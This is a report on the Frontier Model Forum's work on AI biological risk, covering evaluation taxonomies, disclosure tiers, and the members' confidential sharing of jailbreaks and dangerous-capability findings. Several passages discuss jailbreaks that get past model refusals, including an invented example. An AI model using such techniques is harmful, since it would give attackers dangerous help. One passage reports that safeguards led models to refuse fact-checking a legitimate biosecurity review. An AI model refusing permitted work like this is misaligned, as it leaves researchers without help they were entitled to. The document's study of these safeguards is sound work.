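# The Frontier Model Forum's work on biological risk and the AI industry's joint positions, 2023 to 2026

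## The Forum's founding and its programme on biological risk, 2023 to 2024

The Frontier Model Forum ("the Forum") is a non-profit through which leading AI companies work out common positions on the safety of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It concentrates on severe dangers to the public, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and advanced cyberattacks.

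The Forum has run a separate programme on biology since 2024. Experts from rival companies meet to discuss how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, which results should cause alarm, and how a company should respond to them. The Forum publishes much of the outcome as issue briefs, short papers stating what experts at member companies broadly agree on. Most arguments about the Forum stem from the fact that these briefs are not binding. Legislators could write a standard that competitors already share into law, or they could treat it as a reason not to legislate.

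### Why companies worry about biology

A model that can explain a laboratory technique and work out why an experiment failed is useful in the same way to a student, a vaccine developer or someone who wants to cause an outbreak. The company running the model often can't tell which of them is asking.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) sets out two ways AI's help could lead to serious harm. The brief covers AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) operating biological tools (specialised models trained on biological data), but the distinction applies more widely. First, AI can lower the barrier to entry by giving untrained people enough instruction and troubleshooting to do something dangerous. The model needn't provide any information that is new to science. Second, AI can raise the ceiling of harm by helping skilled people design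 something worse than they could have made alone. Companies should test their models with beginners to assess the first risk and with experts to assess the second.

The companies began managing biological risk from AI before anyone had established how large it was. In an August 2024 progress update, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that general-purpose AI systems "may also amplify or introduce biological threats to public safety". Nearly a year later, in *Latest from the FMF*, an update on research grants, the Forum still called it a critical question whether frontier models could enable malicious actors to do dangerous virology.

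### Uplift and thresholds: a worked example

Suppose 200 people with no training in biology try to grow a harmless strain of yeast in a laboratory. Half of them may use the internet, and 10 of those 100 succeed. The other half may use the internet and an AI model, and 25 succeed. (The numbers are invented.)

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other available resources. Here it is 15 percentage points, or a success rate two and a half times as high. The baseline is the resources available to the comparison group, in this case the internet. The participants are novices, meaning people without specialist training in biology, though studies and companies define the term differently.

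If someone repeated the trial two years later, when the internet was full of free chatbots, 20 people in the comparison group might succeed, while the group with the model still got 25. Uplift would have fallen from 15 points to 5, although the model was exactly as helpful as before. The choice of baseline matters because, if the baseline rises with every release, each new model can look like a small addition to what people already had, even while the total ability of untrained people increases greatly. The Forum's August 2024 update listed a version of this problem, whether to evaluate a model for "marginal or absolute risk", among the decisions testers have to make. In this example, marginal risk corresponds to the uplift of 15 or 5 points, and absolute risk to the 25 people who succeed with the model.

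A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a model needs more assessment or stronger safeguards. Suppose the company decided before the trial that any model that at least doubles novices' success rate must have extra protections before release. The model meets this threshold against the old baseline (10 to 25) but not against the new one (20 to 25). A safety framework is the published policy that contains this rule and names the safeguards that follow from it.

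According to the Frontier Model Forum, all its members signed the Frontier Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The commitments required each signatory to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each company wrote its own framework, and the Forum looked for the elements they had in common.

### The launch and its critics

The four founders announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. In the joint text, as published by Anthropic (2023), they described it as an industry body with four aims: to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with policymakers and others, and support the use of AI against society's biggest challenges. The Forum's present mandates are reworded versions of the first three aims and omit the fourth.

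The four companies founded the Forum days after they and other AI developers had made voluntary commitments at the White House. The news report *Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Found Frontier Model Forum* (2023) linked the two events, saying the new group would promote best practices in line with emerging rules and norms, including the White House commitment to come up with safety principles. No statute backed the commitments, and the Forum gave the companies a place to work out together what keeping them would involve.

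Critics responded the same day. PYMNTS's *Big Tech's 'Frontier Model Forum' Tackles 'Responsible AI'*, citing the Financial Times, reported sceptics' charge that the Forum was a way for the companies to avoid stronger government regulation. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the focus on a fear that "machines will come alive". The charge about regulation applies fully to the biological work. Bender's objection applies less to it than to some other parts of AI safety, because the biological danger is a person with bad intentions using a helpful machine, which does not have to come alive.

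Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, reported the Forum's launch for Fortune under a headline that called it possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". Confino described the Forum as a trade organisation and as one of a series of agreements by AI developers to regulate themselves.

In their launch statements, the founders answered these charges only indirectly. One statement, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic join forces to promote safe AI development* (2023), was that companies creating AI "have a responsibility to ensure that it is safe". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had also already invited "regulatory interventions" in testimony to Congress that May, as Confino noted. Neither point answers the objection that the Forum could forestall binding rules, meaning weaken or delay them by offering voluntary ones.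 A company can forestall a law without opposing it if the voluntary version comes first and looks adequate. In July 2023, though, nobody could show that the Forum had done this, because it had not yet acted.

### Who belongs

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024. The Forum said that, to join, both had to show that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of putting safety measures into their development process. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, welcomed the chance to work on "identifying and sharing best practices".

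The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists more specific entry conditions than that announcement. A company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose public safety risks and disclose its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It must have review processes that may lead it to delay or suspend a model's release. It must also support outside safety research and commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years. The criteria don't require a company to follow issue briefs.

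For membership purposes, the Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A company can therefore trail the leader by several months and still qualify. The Forum chose this broad definition to bring in more of the companies that could contribute.

Six companies were members in 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each had a seat on the board, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), published that December. Meta's position since then is a little less certain. In November 2026 the Forum released a scheme for rating cyber jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Officials from the other five companies supplied supporting statements, but Meta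 supplied none. This is weak evidence that Meta has left, and the news list on the Forum's *Publications* page, which runs to 2026, has no notice of a member leaving or joining, so six remains the best count.

### Who governs it and who pays

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page lists three mandates: identifying best practices and supporting the development of standards, advancing the science of AI safety and security, and helping government, academia, civil society and industry share information. Chris Meserole is the executive director, and an operating board of representatives from the member companies oversees the organisation.

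Most of the Forum's board members worked on government relations and public policy at their companies. The annual report lists Anthropic's representative as its head of global affairs, OpenAI's as its head of national security policy, Google DeepMind's as its head of frontier policy and public affairs, and Meta's as a director of AI policy and governance. Microsoft sent its chief responsible AI officer, and Amazon sent a director from its cloud business. The biologists took part at a lower level, in the working groups.

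In the launch announcement, the founders also promised an advisory board to help guide the Forum's strategy and priorities. In September 2024 the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page still described a global advisory board with leaders from academia and civil society, but by September 2026 the Forum had removed that sentence. Outside scientists contribute to the Forum's work, but only the companies' own representatives have a formal role in directing it.

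The companies also fund the Forum through membership fees. The Forum reports operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which is very little for firms of this size. Their specialists' time probably costs the members more than the fees. The AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research, has separate backing from the four founders and several philanthropies.

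### The promise not to lobby

The Forum states on its mission page that it "does not engage in lobbying". It imposed this restriction on itself. As a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues such as trade associations and chambers of commerce, it is allowed to lobby, and many organisations in that category exist largely to do so. In its August 2024 update, the Forum described its purpose in dealing with the public and policymakers as "to inform and educate, not to lobby".

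The Forum does, however, talk to the US government a good deal. Its publications page lists five sets of comments submitted to US government bodies between September 2024 and March 2026, including one on the safety of chemical and biological AI models and one on the federal AI Action Plan. On 4 June 2026 Meserole testified before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026). None of this contradicts the Forum's promise not to lobby, at least in law, because federal lobbying rules exempt both congressional testimony and written answers to a published request for comment. But the promise covers only lobbying, and the Forum plainly hopes to influence policy in other ways.

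The promise also covers only the Forum. Its members lobby on their own account, so it helps to distinguish the Forum's publications from individual companies' lobbying and from joint statements by company leaders. The Forum's publications record what company experts could agree on, whereas leaders can use joint statements to ask for legislation outright. The main example in biology is the June 2026 letter in which rival chief executives asked Congress to require synthesis screening, the checking of orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and of the customers who place them, before anything is made or shipped. The Forum cited that letter in its brief on agents the following month, but the request to Congress came only from the signatories.

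The companies also speak and lobby individually, and their positions differ. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, compared plans that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published by July 2026. All three wanted independent testing and a US-led body, but they disagreed about the federal government's role. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, examined the separate statements of five developers and found a variety of proposals without clear rules. So even if the Forum publishes a threshold, a given member won't necessarily support a law containing it.

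One recent plan fits none of these categories. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to reporting by The Information summarised in Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. It is modelled on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, and would operate without government oversight. The companies reportedly wanted federal oversight at first, but gave up on it when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. This doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the charge that self-regulation is meant to forestall government regulation. Critics still object to self-regulation, and Stan counted among them Clegg, who spoke for Meta when it joined the Forum.

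### The biological workstream

By August 2024 the Forum had set up a workstream on AI and biology, alongside others on cyber threats and the security of the models. The Forum said that an internal standing group brought together biosafety experts from the member companies, and that workshops added biosecurity experts from academic, industry and government laboratories. According to the annual report, the working group met bi-monthly, with internal and external experts taking part.

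According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page, members want shared threat models (accounts of who might cause harm and how), shared ways to evaluate models, shared measures against misuse, and common approaches to thresholds. These goals depend on one another in roughly that order. If two companies disagree about whether the likely attacker is a novice or a trained scientist, they will build different tests, and a common threshold can't be applied to both sets of results.

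Specialists usually use "biosafety" for preventing accidents, such as a laboratory infection, and "biosecurity" for preventing theft and deliberate misuse. The Forum has mostly used "biosafety" for the whole subject, although its main concern is deliberate misuse, and its phrases "biosafety evaluation" and "biosafety threshold" have little to do with laboratory accidents. Its usage has since shifted, and the July 2026 brief on agents uses "biosecurity" throughout.

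Publications on AI and biological threats can create an information hazard, the risk that true information helps someone cause harm. They can also create an attention hazard by pointing people towards a danger they hadn't considered. The Frontier Model Forum therefore undertakes to publish material on the subject only "after careful review and deliberation by domain experts". The principle is hard to object to, but an outsider who finds a brief vague can't tell whether the companies held something back for safety, disagreed, or had nothing more precise to offer.

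In its first year and a half, the Forum issued papers on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), on measuring the computing power used in training, and on security, but no brief on biology. Its first listed publication specifically on biological models was a comment it sent to the US AI Safety Institute on 3 December 2024, answering the agency's questions about chemical and biological AI models. The first biological issue brief followed on 20 December. The Forum drew on experts at its member companies and a group of outside specialists to write it, and began with the basic question of what kinds of test exist.

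## Agreeing how to test models and what to publish, December 2024 to March 2025

On 20 December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum published its first biological brief, *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Companies were already testing their models for dangerous biological abilities, but the tests varied so widely in purpose and design that their results were hard to compare. The taxonomy sorts tests by how testers examine a model (method) and which ability they look for (domain). In March 2025, the Forum published guidance on how much of the results a company should make public.

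### Three methods

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers can give to different models, usually with automatic scoring. In a red-team exercise, people act as attackers and try to get harmful help from a model, changing their approach when it refuses. A controlled study measures uplift in people, as in the invented yeast trial.

Benchmarks are easy to repeat, and anyone can compare their scores. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the published biological tests of eight developers. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg concluded that a low benchmark score is a good sign but that a high one is very hard to interpret. One of their examples is ProtocolQA, in which a model has to spot errors that the test's makers planted in published laboratory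 protocols, whereas a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

The format of a benchmark can also hide progress. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe what happened when OpenAI ran the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions on troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI had its o3 model choose one answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, exactly the same as the earlier o1. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that wrote the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. (In fairness to OpenAI, SecureBio published its recommendation only after o3's release.)

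Red-teamers can find dangers that nobody thought to write a question about, and they can show whether safeguards hold up against someone who keeps trying. But the result depends heavily on who the red-teamers are and how long they try. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* that evaluators need to be at least as good as attackers at spotting malicious uses. As far as the researchers know, nobody who develops biological benchmarks has ever planned or carried out a biological attack, so test makers have to work from past cases and deduction. Red-teamers presumably lack that experience too.

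Only a controlled study measures uplift directly, but Ho and Berg note that it may exaggerate the danger if the task is too simple or if the researchers supply a laboratory that an attacker would struggle to get. It may also understate the danger because volunteers have less time and determination than someone intent on harm. Such studies are slow and expensive, and developers may release stronger models soon after a study ends. The Forum later helped pay for a controlled study with novices in a real laboratory.

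### Four domains

The Forum's four domains range from general knowledge to independent action by a model. Scientific knowledge covers ordinary biological facts and concepts. Scientific reasoning covers research skills such as reviewing literature and interpreting graphs. Hazardous biological knowledge is the specialised knowledge someone would need at a particular step towards a weapon, including how to work out why a step failed. The Forum divides this domain into six stages: ideation, design, acquisition, building, release and amplification. Automated processes are steps that a model can carry out itself, rather than explain to a person.

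A strong result means something different in each domain. Almost any improvement in a model will raise its scores on general knowledge, but that is weak evidence that it could help someone make a weapon. *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) is the founding outline of an international group of evaluators convened by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and Concordia AI. It explains that a model that knows more facts may not change the danger much if an attacker still lacks materials, practical skill or a laboratory. Evidence that a model can troubleshoot failures or operate scientific tools matters more if that help would get someone past a step they couldn't otherwise complete.

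Tests of safeguards don't fit well into this scheme. The biology taxonomy lists them once as a kind of benchmark and again as a variant of the domain tests. The Forum handled them better in a companion brief published the same day, *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, which also sorts tests by objective. A maximal capability evaluation measures the most a model can do before the company adds safeguards, and a safeguard evaluation measures what harmful help remains afterwards. The distinction matters because a model that refuses every question scores zero whatever it knows, and that score is no longer useful once somebody finds a way around the refusals. The biology grid would have been more useful with this distinction as a third dimension.

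### Placing published tests on the grid

The taxonomy's appendix lists 18 public documents that describe or mention biological tests. Twelve involve benchmarks, six red-teaming and six controlled studies, with some counted more than once. The Forum marked each document's method but not its domain, so it never filled in its own grid. The list is also loose, since it includes a Google DeepMind paper on dangerous capabilities that, according to Ackerman and colleagues, did not cover biological threats.

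Some of the 18 are easy to classify. LAB-Bench, which includes ProtocolQA, is a benchmark of scientific reasoning because it consists of multiple-choice questions about designing protocols, reading figures and handling biological sequences. Meta's uplift trial for Llama 3 was a controlled study and belongs under hazardous knowledge. Ho and Berg describe it as text-based, so it could not test whether people can do the physical work.

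The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is harder to classify. Its makers intended its 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, so its purpose puts it in that category. But Ho and Berg thought many of the questions resembled a science quiz, which would put the benchmark under general scientific knowledge. A developer could report a WMDP score under either category.

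Three methods and four domains make 12 cells, and some are empty for good reason. A controlled study of automated processes is nearly a contradiction, because such a study measures what people achieve and the domain concerns what a model does without them. The important gap was in tests of automation itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on the risks of current models, still listed autonomous biological research and language models' use of specialised biological tools among the abilities it had not assessed. In its July 2026 brief on agents, the Frontier Model Forum warned that combining agents with such tools may create abilities that testers would miss if they examined each alone.

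### Three tiers of disclosure

The Frontier Model Forum published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* on 18 March 2025. Its starting principle is that information should circulate more widely only when there is high confidence that this won't create an information hazard or an attention hazard. The brief sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers.

- **Public.** Anyone may read the research question, the general field of biology, the broad method, the participants' background, the models tested, sample tasks, how the testers analysed the results, the main findings and the study's limitations. For public benchmarks, companies should publish the methods and results in full.
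- **Trusted networks.** Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key vendors may also see the full threat model, the detailed method, the detailed interpretation of the results, and the techniques used to draw out the model's abilities.
- **Private.** Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets stay with the developer and the few others who need them, such as evaluators and national security agencies.

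Eight of the 18 kinds carry an asterisk, meaning that the right tier depends on the results. For instance, a company should normally name the model it tested, unless the test uncovered an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase the danger. It may share a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

An awkward consequence of the asterisks is that the public learns more about models that lack dangerous abilities than about models that have them, although the reasons for publishing more in one case and less in the other each make sense. Some of the experts the Forum consulted wanted more openness than usual when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check such a claim. When a model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers may choose to publish little more than the overall level of risk.

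The experts also disagreed about elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. Testers may write special prompts, give the model tools, train it further on relevant material, or build software that lets it plan and act (scaffolding). Without knowing what they did, a reader can't tell whether a poor result reflects the model's limits or inadequate testing. But an effective method for drawing out dangerous abilities is also useful to an attacker. According to a footnote in the brief, many experts wanted companies to publish details of their elicitation methods, but there was not enough consensus to put them in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggested that a company might publish the number of hours spent or a general principle, such as the use of tools. Neither would obviously help an attacker, so this seems the least a company should publish.

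### An outside standard, and one report sorted both ways

In August 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for model reports, the documents companies publish about the testing of a new model. Its 28 criteria cover what a report must contain for outsiders to judge a chemical or biological benchmark. Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a fuller one, worth a whole point. The information has to be in the report itself. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a company could get full marks for openly describing a bad test.

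Most of the eight authors worked at research organisations outside the companies, including SecureBio, the evaluator METR and the research institute GovAI. The authors consulted 23 experts, some of them at AI companies. STREAM is therefore independent of the Forum but not opposed to it. Its authors cite the Forum's work on information hazards and accept that some details should stay secret.

In this invented example, a company tests an unreleased model on laboratory troubleshooting in virology, using 200 questions it wrote itself. The model gets 61% right and a group of specialists gets 48%. The testers spend 300 hours on elicitation, give the model web search and build special software for it. One of them also finds wording that reliably gets past the model's refusals. The table shows where each part of the company's report would go.

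| Content | The Forum's tiers | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Research question, field and limitations | Public | Public, with the type of attacker and the test's relevance |
| The scores of 61% and 48% | Public, unless the result is too sensitive | Public, with a measure of uncertainty |
| One sample question, with the virus's name removed | Public | Public, with a note on whether it is typical |
| The other 199 questions | Private | Not required |
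| The 300 hours and the use of web search | Possibly public | Web search public; hours not strictly required |
| Prompts, software and computing limits | Trusted networks | Public for full marks, or vouched for by an outside body |
| What the scores imply about danger, and why | Verdict public, detailed reasoning for trusted networks | Public, including what result would have changed the verdict |
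| The words that defeat the refusals | Private until fixed | Secret, if an outside body has seen them |

The two schemes agree on much, including the redacted sample question. They differ on elicitation, as the table shows, but their disagreement over interpretation matters more. Under the Forum's tiers, the public gets a score and a general verdict, while trusted experts get the detailed reasoning that links the score to the verdict. McCaslin and colleagues want the company to say which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it decided this before running the test. Otherwise a company could see a score of 61% and then decide that the worrying level was 70%.

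STREAM also requires a company that withholds details to show them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and to print that body's statement in the report. The Forum's tiers have no such requirement, and the company can decide for itself what is too dangerous to publish. STREAM's arrangement is better because it gives the public a reason to believe the report without giving attackers the withheld details. But it depends on outside bodies having enough staff and early access to models. In 2025 they often lacked that access, and developers were often not keen to give it.

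Reed and colleagues, who had all helped write STREAM, compared it with OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies had published the reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed. Of the 23 applicable criteria, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave a sample benchmark question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete account of what evidence would have changed its conclusions.

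The reports lacked sample questions, although the Forum had said in its March tiers that a report on a benchmark should include one, redacted if necessary. All three companies were members. Anthropic, for example, reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them. The o3 report came out less than a month after the tiers, which may have been too soon to change anything, but Google DeepMind had more than three months. The reports are the most direct evidence of whether the brief changed what members published, and they are not encouraging. But three reports are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was becoming more detailed over time.

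### How good is the case for secrecy?

The argument for secrecy is that a thorough test of whether a model can help with a weapon partly describes how to get that help. A published list of the questions the model answered well would show an attacker where to begin. Researchers with no product to protect have reached the same conclusion. Ackerman and colleagues broke down a bacterial attack into 117 tasks to generate test questions. They published the broad categories but restricted the ordered list to vetted users because it might serve as a blueprint for an attack.

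This justifies withholding much less than companies withhold. Ho and Berg looked at Anthropic's trial of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. People using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set one of its danger thresholds at five times that baseline, or 125%. Reaching that threshold would be impossible unless scores could go above 100%, and Anthropic's report did not give the range. Publishing the range would not help anyone build a weapon. Ho and Berg concluded that information hazards are unlikely to fully explain such gaps.

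Commercial interest is another explanation, and the Forum is fairly open about it. The tiers list "proprietary concerns" alongside misuse as a reason for keeping training data private. A company may be entitled to protect a trade secret, but the public should treat that differently from a danger to life, and the tiers let a company withhold information without saying which reason applies. Companies also have an incentive to find less danger than there is, since a worrying result can mean extra safeguards and delay. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and the tobacco industry's selective funding of research as examples of what can happen when a business supplies the evidence that its own products are safe.

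Test reports can include more detail without obvious harm. In 2026, SecureBio reported on a version of an OpenAI model that it had tested before release. The model scored 52.0% on the VCT, with a margin of 0.3 points, and beat every specialist who had taken the test. SecureBio also stated that the model had refused none of the questions, which means refusals did not lower its score. These details help readers interpret the result and would not help anyone grow a virus.

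### From scores to risk

However well it is reported, a test score doesn't estimate risk unless someone specifies who the attacker is, what they have to work with and which obstacle the model would remove. In December 2024, the same month as the Forum's taxonomy, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) warned policymakers against relying on or mandating assessments that lacked "theoretical validity or methodological rigor". It called for more precise threat models and more realistic experiments. Nearly two years later, NTI stated that capability tests, safeguard tests and uplift studies do not measure biological risk directly.

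This gap is the main theme of Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), a review of hundreds of papers. Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, examines what biosecurity tests measure, how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk, and what work remains. Turner also set AI agents to check the manuscript's facts, but safeguards around the subject led nearly every model to refuse at some point, so Turner checked it by rereading instead.

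SecureBio, the organisation behind the VCT, said in its *2025 in Review* that how benchmark performance translates into changes in real-world risk was an open question. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, likewise began from the observation that models were improving on biology benchmarks but it remained unclear whether they helped novices.

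High scores do reflect some real capability. SecureBio's AI team tested AI-written protocols in a laboratory and confirmed that they worked, according to *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk by a member of the team. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how well each question separates strong candidates from weak ones. They found that many benchmark tasks no longer tell models apart. The recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which researchers believe matter most for real-world danger.

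This has changed what benchmarks are good for. They were most clearly useful for ruling out danger, because if a model did much worse than specialists, a company could reasonably conclude that it would not replace one. SecureBio's virologists averaged about 22% on VCT questions in their own specialities, even with the internet. Models now score more than twice that, so the test can no longer rule out danger from the strongest ones, and a high score has never clearly shown whether a model is dangerous.

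*Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), a newsletter on AI and biology, describes a way to use a large, expensive uplift study to choose cheaper tests for new models. Researchers could record where people in the study failed and where the model helped them succeed. They could then find benchmark questions that test the same abilities and rerun only those questions on each new model. The approach would work only as long as people kept using models in roughly the same way.

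Another method is to ask people for informed guesses. In GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the author, along with six subject specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), estimated the yearly deaths to expect from epidemics started by lone attackers. This produces a figure for risk, which no benchmark does, but its accuracy depends on the judgement of the people making the estimates.

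### Who took up the taxonomy

Other evaluators have used the Forum's terms more than its grid. Ackerman and colleagues quote its definition of a benchmark and then argue that existing benchmarks miss important parts of the threat. They write that scattered questions don't show whether a model can guide someone through a whole task, and that most tests don't account for the differences between a small extremist cell and a state. Their own scheme for bacterial threats has nine categories and 27 elements, and covers non-biological matters such as avoiding detection. Their use of the Forum's definition was not independent, because the Forum supported the project through the AI Safety Fund, which also supported the VCT, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*.

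STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, cites the taxonomy as a guide to the available methods but covers only one of them, the benchmark. NTI's working group plans to build on existing classifications, including the Forum's, by separating what a test examines from what its results can establish. That would fix the main weakness of the 2024 grid. The group also plans a common reporting template. It draws on evaluators in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, while the Forum's members are American.

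The Forum called both of its briefs preliminary. It said it would map specific threats onto the taxonomy to find gaps in testing, and that the reporting tiers would need regular review. Its list of publications, which runs to the end of July 2026, includes no revised version of either brief. NTI's group may take over some of this work, but its participants can discuss only information that is already public. The Forum's members agreed on their own confidential channel for findings too sensitive to publish, and announced it ten days after the reporting tiers.

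## Sharing warnings between competitors, March 2025 to 2026

Ten days after publishing the reporting tiers, the Forum announced that its members had agreed to warn one another in confidence about dangers they found in their models. Competitors can urgently need to know about findings that are too sensitive to publish, because a method that defeats one company's safeguards may well defeat another's.

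### What the companies signed

All six member firms signed the agreement, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum had spent about a year working with the firms' experts and lawyers on what the firms could share and which legal protections they needed. It had also tried the idea on a small scale, helping to notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on malicious use of its models.

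The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and this category includes information about who is responsible and how they work. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with developing a biological weapon.

Sharing is voluntary, so a company that has signed the agreement may still withhold a finding. Only members take part, and the agreement gives governments and the public no right to see anything.

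### How a biological warning would travel

If the invented company that tested its unreleased model on virology were a member, it would be allowed to send two findings to the other five members through the Forum's confidential channel. It could share the model's ability to outscore specialists because that is a capability of concern, and the wording that gets past the model's refusals because that is a vulnerability.

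Recipients may use the warning only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief of 12 May 2026, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses. A recipient may test the wording on its own model, add it to a test set, or generate similar examples and train the model to refuse them. It may not use the virology result to improve its next model's ability in virology.

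Someone who breaks into an account or uses a jailbreak clearly counts as a threat. It is harder to classify a paying customer who asks a series of innocent-looking questions about a dangerous virus, because that person has neither gained unauthorised access nor obviously manipulated the model. Other companies might still badly want to know about the customer, who could take the next question to a different chatbot. The Forum's definition includes "potential threat actors", which may cover this case, but its published examples don't settle the matter.

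The Forum has not described any deadline for sending a warning or any duty to act on one. In the example, the first company could delay its warning until its own model was safe, or until after the launch. It would have a commercial reason to wait, since competitors could learn from the virology result how good the new model is.

### The first year

On 16 February 2026, the Forum reported on the agreement's first year in its *Progress Update*. It had drawn up rules and procedures for all three categories and built a legal and technical system for exchanging information securely. The system was also meant to protect the companies' intellectual property and keep them within antitrust law. The Forum said members had "successfully shared the covered information", and mentioned security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

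The update contains no figures. It leaves out how many warnings the members exchanged, whether all six contributed, and how long anyone took to fix a problem. The May brief added that shared information had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no example either.

The update also describes no individual biological case. Members say they shared covered information, a category that includes biological capabilities, so there may have been some. The only specific biological result is a set of resources for handling dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The resources include documents on emerging practice for what models should answer, and datasets for testing the models. The Forum said it hoped to share more about them later in 2026. They could be very useful, since every member has to decide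 daily which virology questions to answer, but they are not warnings that a particular model has become dangerous.

Keeping the number of warnings secret is hard to defend, although there is good reason to keep their content secret. An annual total for each category, with the share that led a recipient to change something, would not help an attacker. It would help outsiders tell whether the six companies that signed the agreement warn each other often or only swap jailbreaks occasionally. Publishing the agreement itself would also help, but the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists only the announcement, the update and the May brief.

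The Forum planned to try sharing warnings with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and was still working on this in May. This matters for biology because a would-be attacker can choose the least protected model, which may belong to a company outside the six that receive the warnings.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The May brief mainly distinguished three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of knowledge, usually before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a specified kind of event, normally because a law or agreement requires it. Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it, mostly done by the affected company's own staff.

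The Forum wants governments to keep voluntary sharing from triggering reporting duties, because companies' lawyers would tell them to say less if telling a competitor about a near miss automatically meant having to report it to a regulator. It asks for "clearer frameworks and protections" so that companies can share without fear of penalties, lawsuits or losing competitive position. It also wants precise definitions of a reportable incident, written with input from those who would have to report, and deadlines that leave time to investigate.

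Most of this is sensible. A regulator that receives thousands of reports about trivial errors may miss the serious one, and a report written within hours will often be wrong. But in biology, the most important warning would probably come from a test, before anybody had been harmed. If the law defines an incident as something that has already happened, a company could discover that its model gives dangerous help to novices and have no duty to tell anyone. The Forum leaves lower-risk incidents and early warning signs to voluntary channels. Mandatory reporting would need to cover alarming test results, and companies that help write the definition of an incident have a reason to exclude them.

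Two days after the brief came out, the Forum presented it at a workshop held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. This gave the Forum's definitions an official audience. NIST hosts the slides, also called *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), on its website, though this does not imply endorsement. The slides omit the request for legal protection and state that the Forum "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

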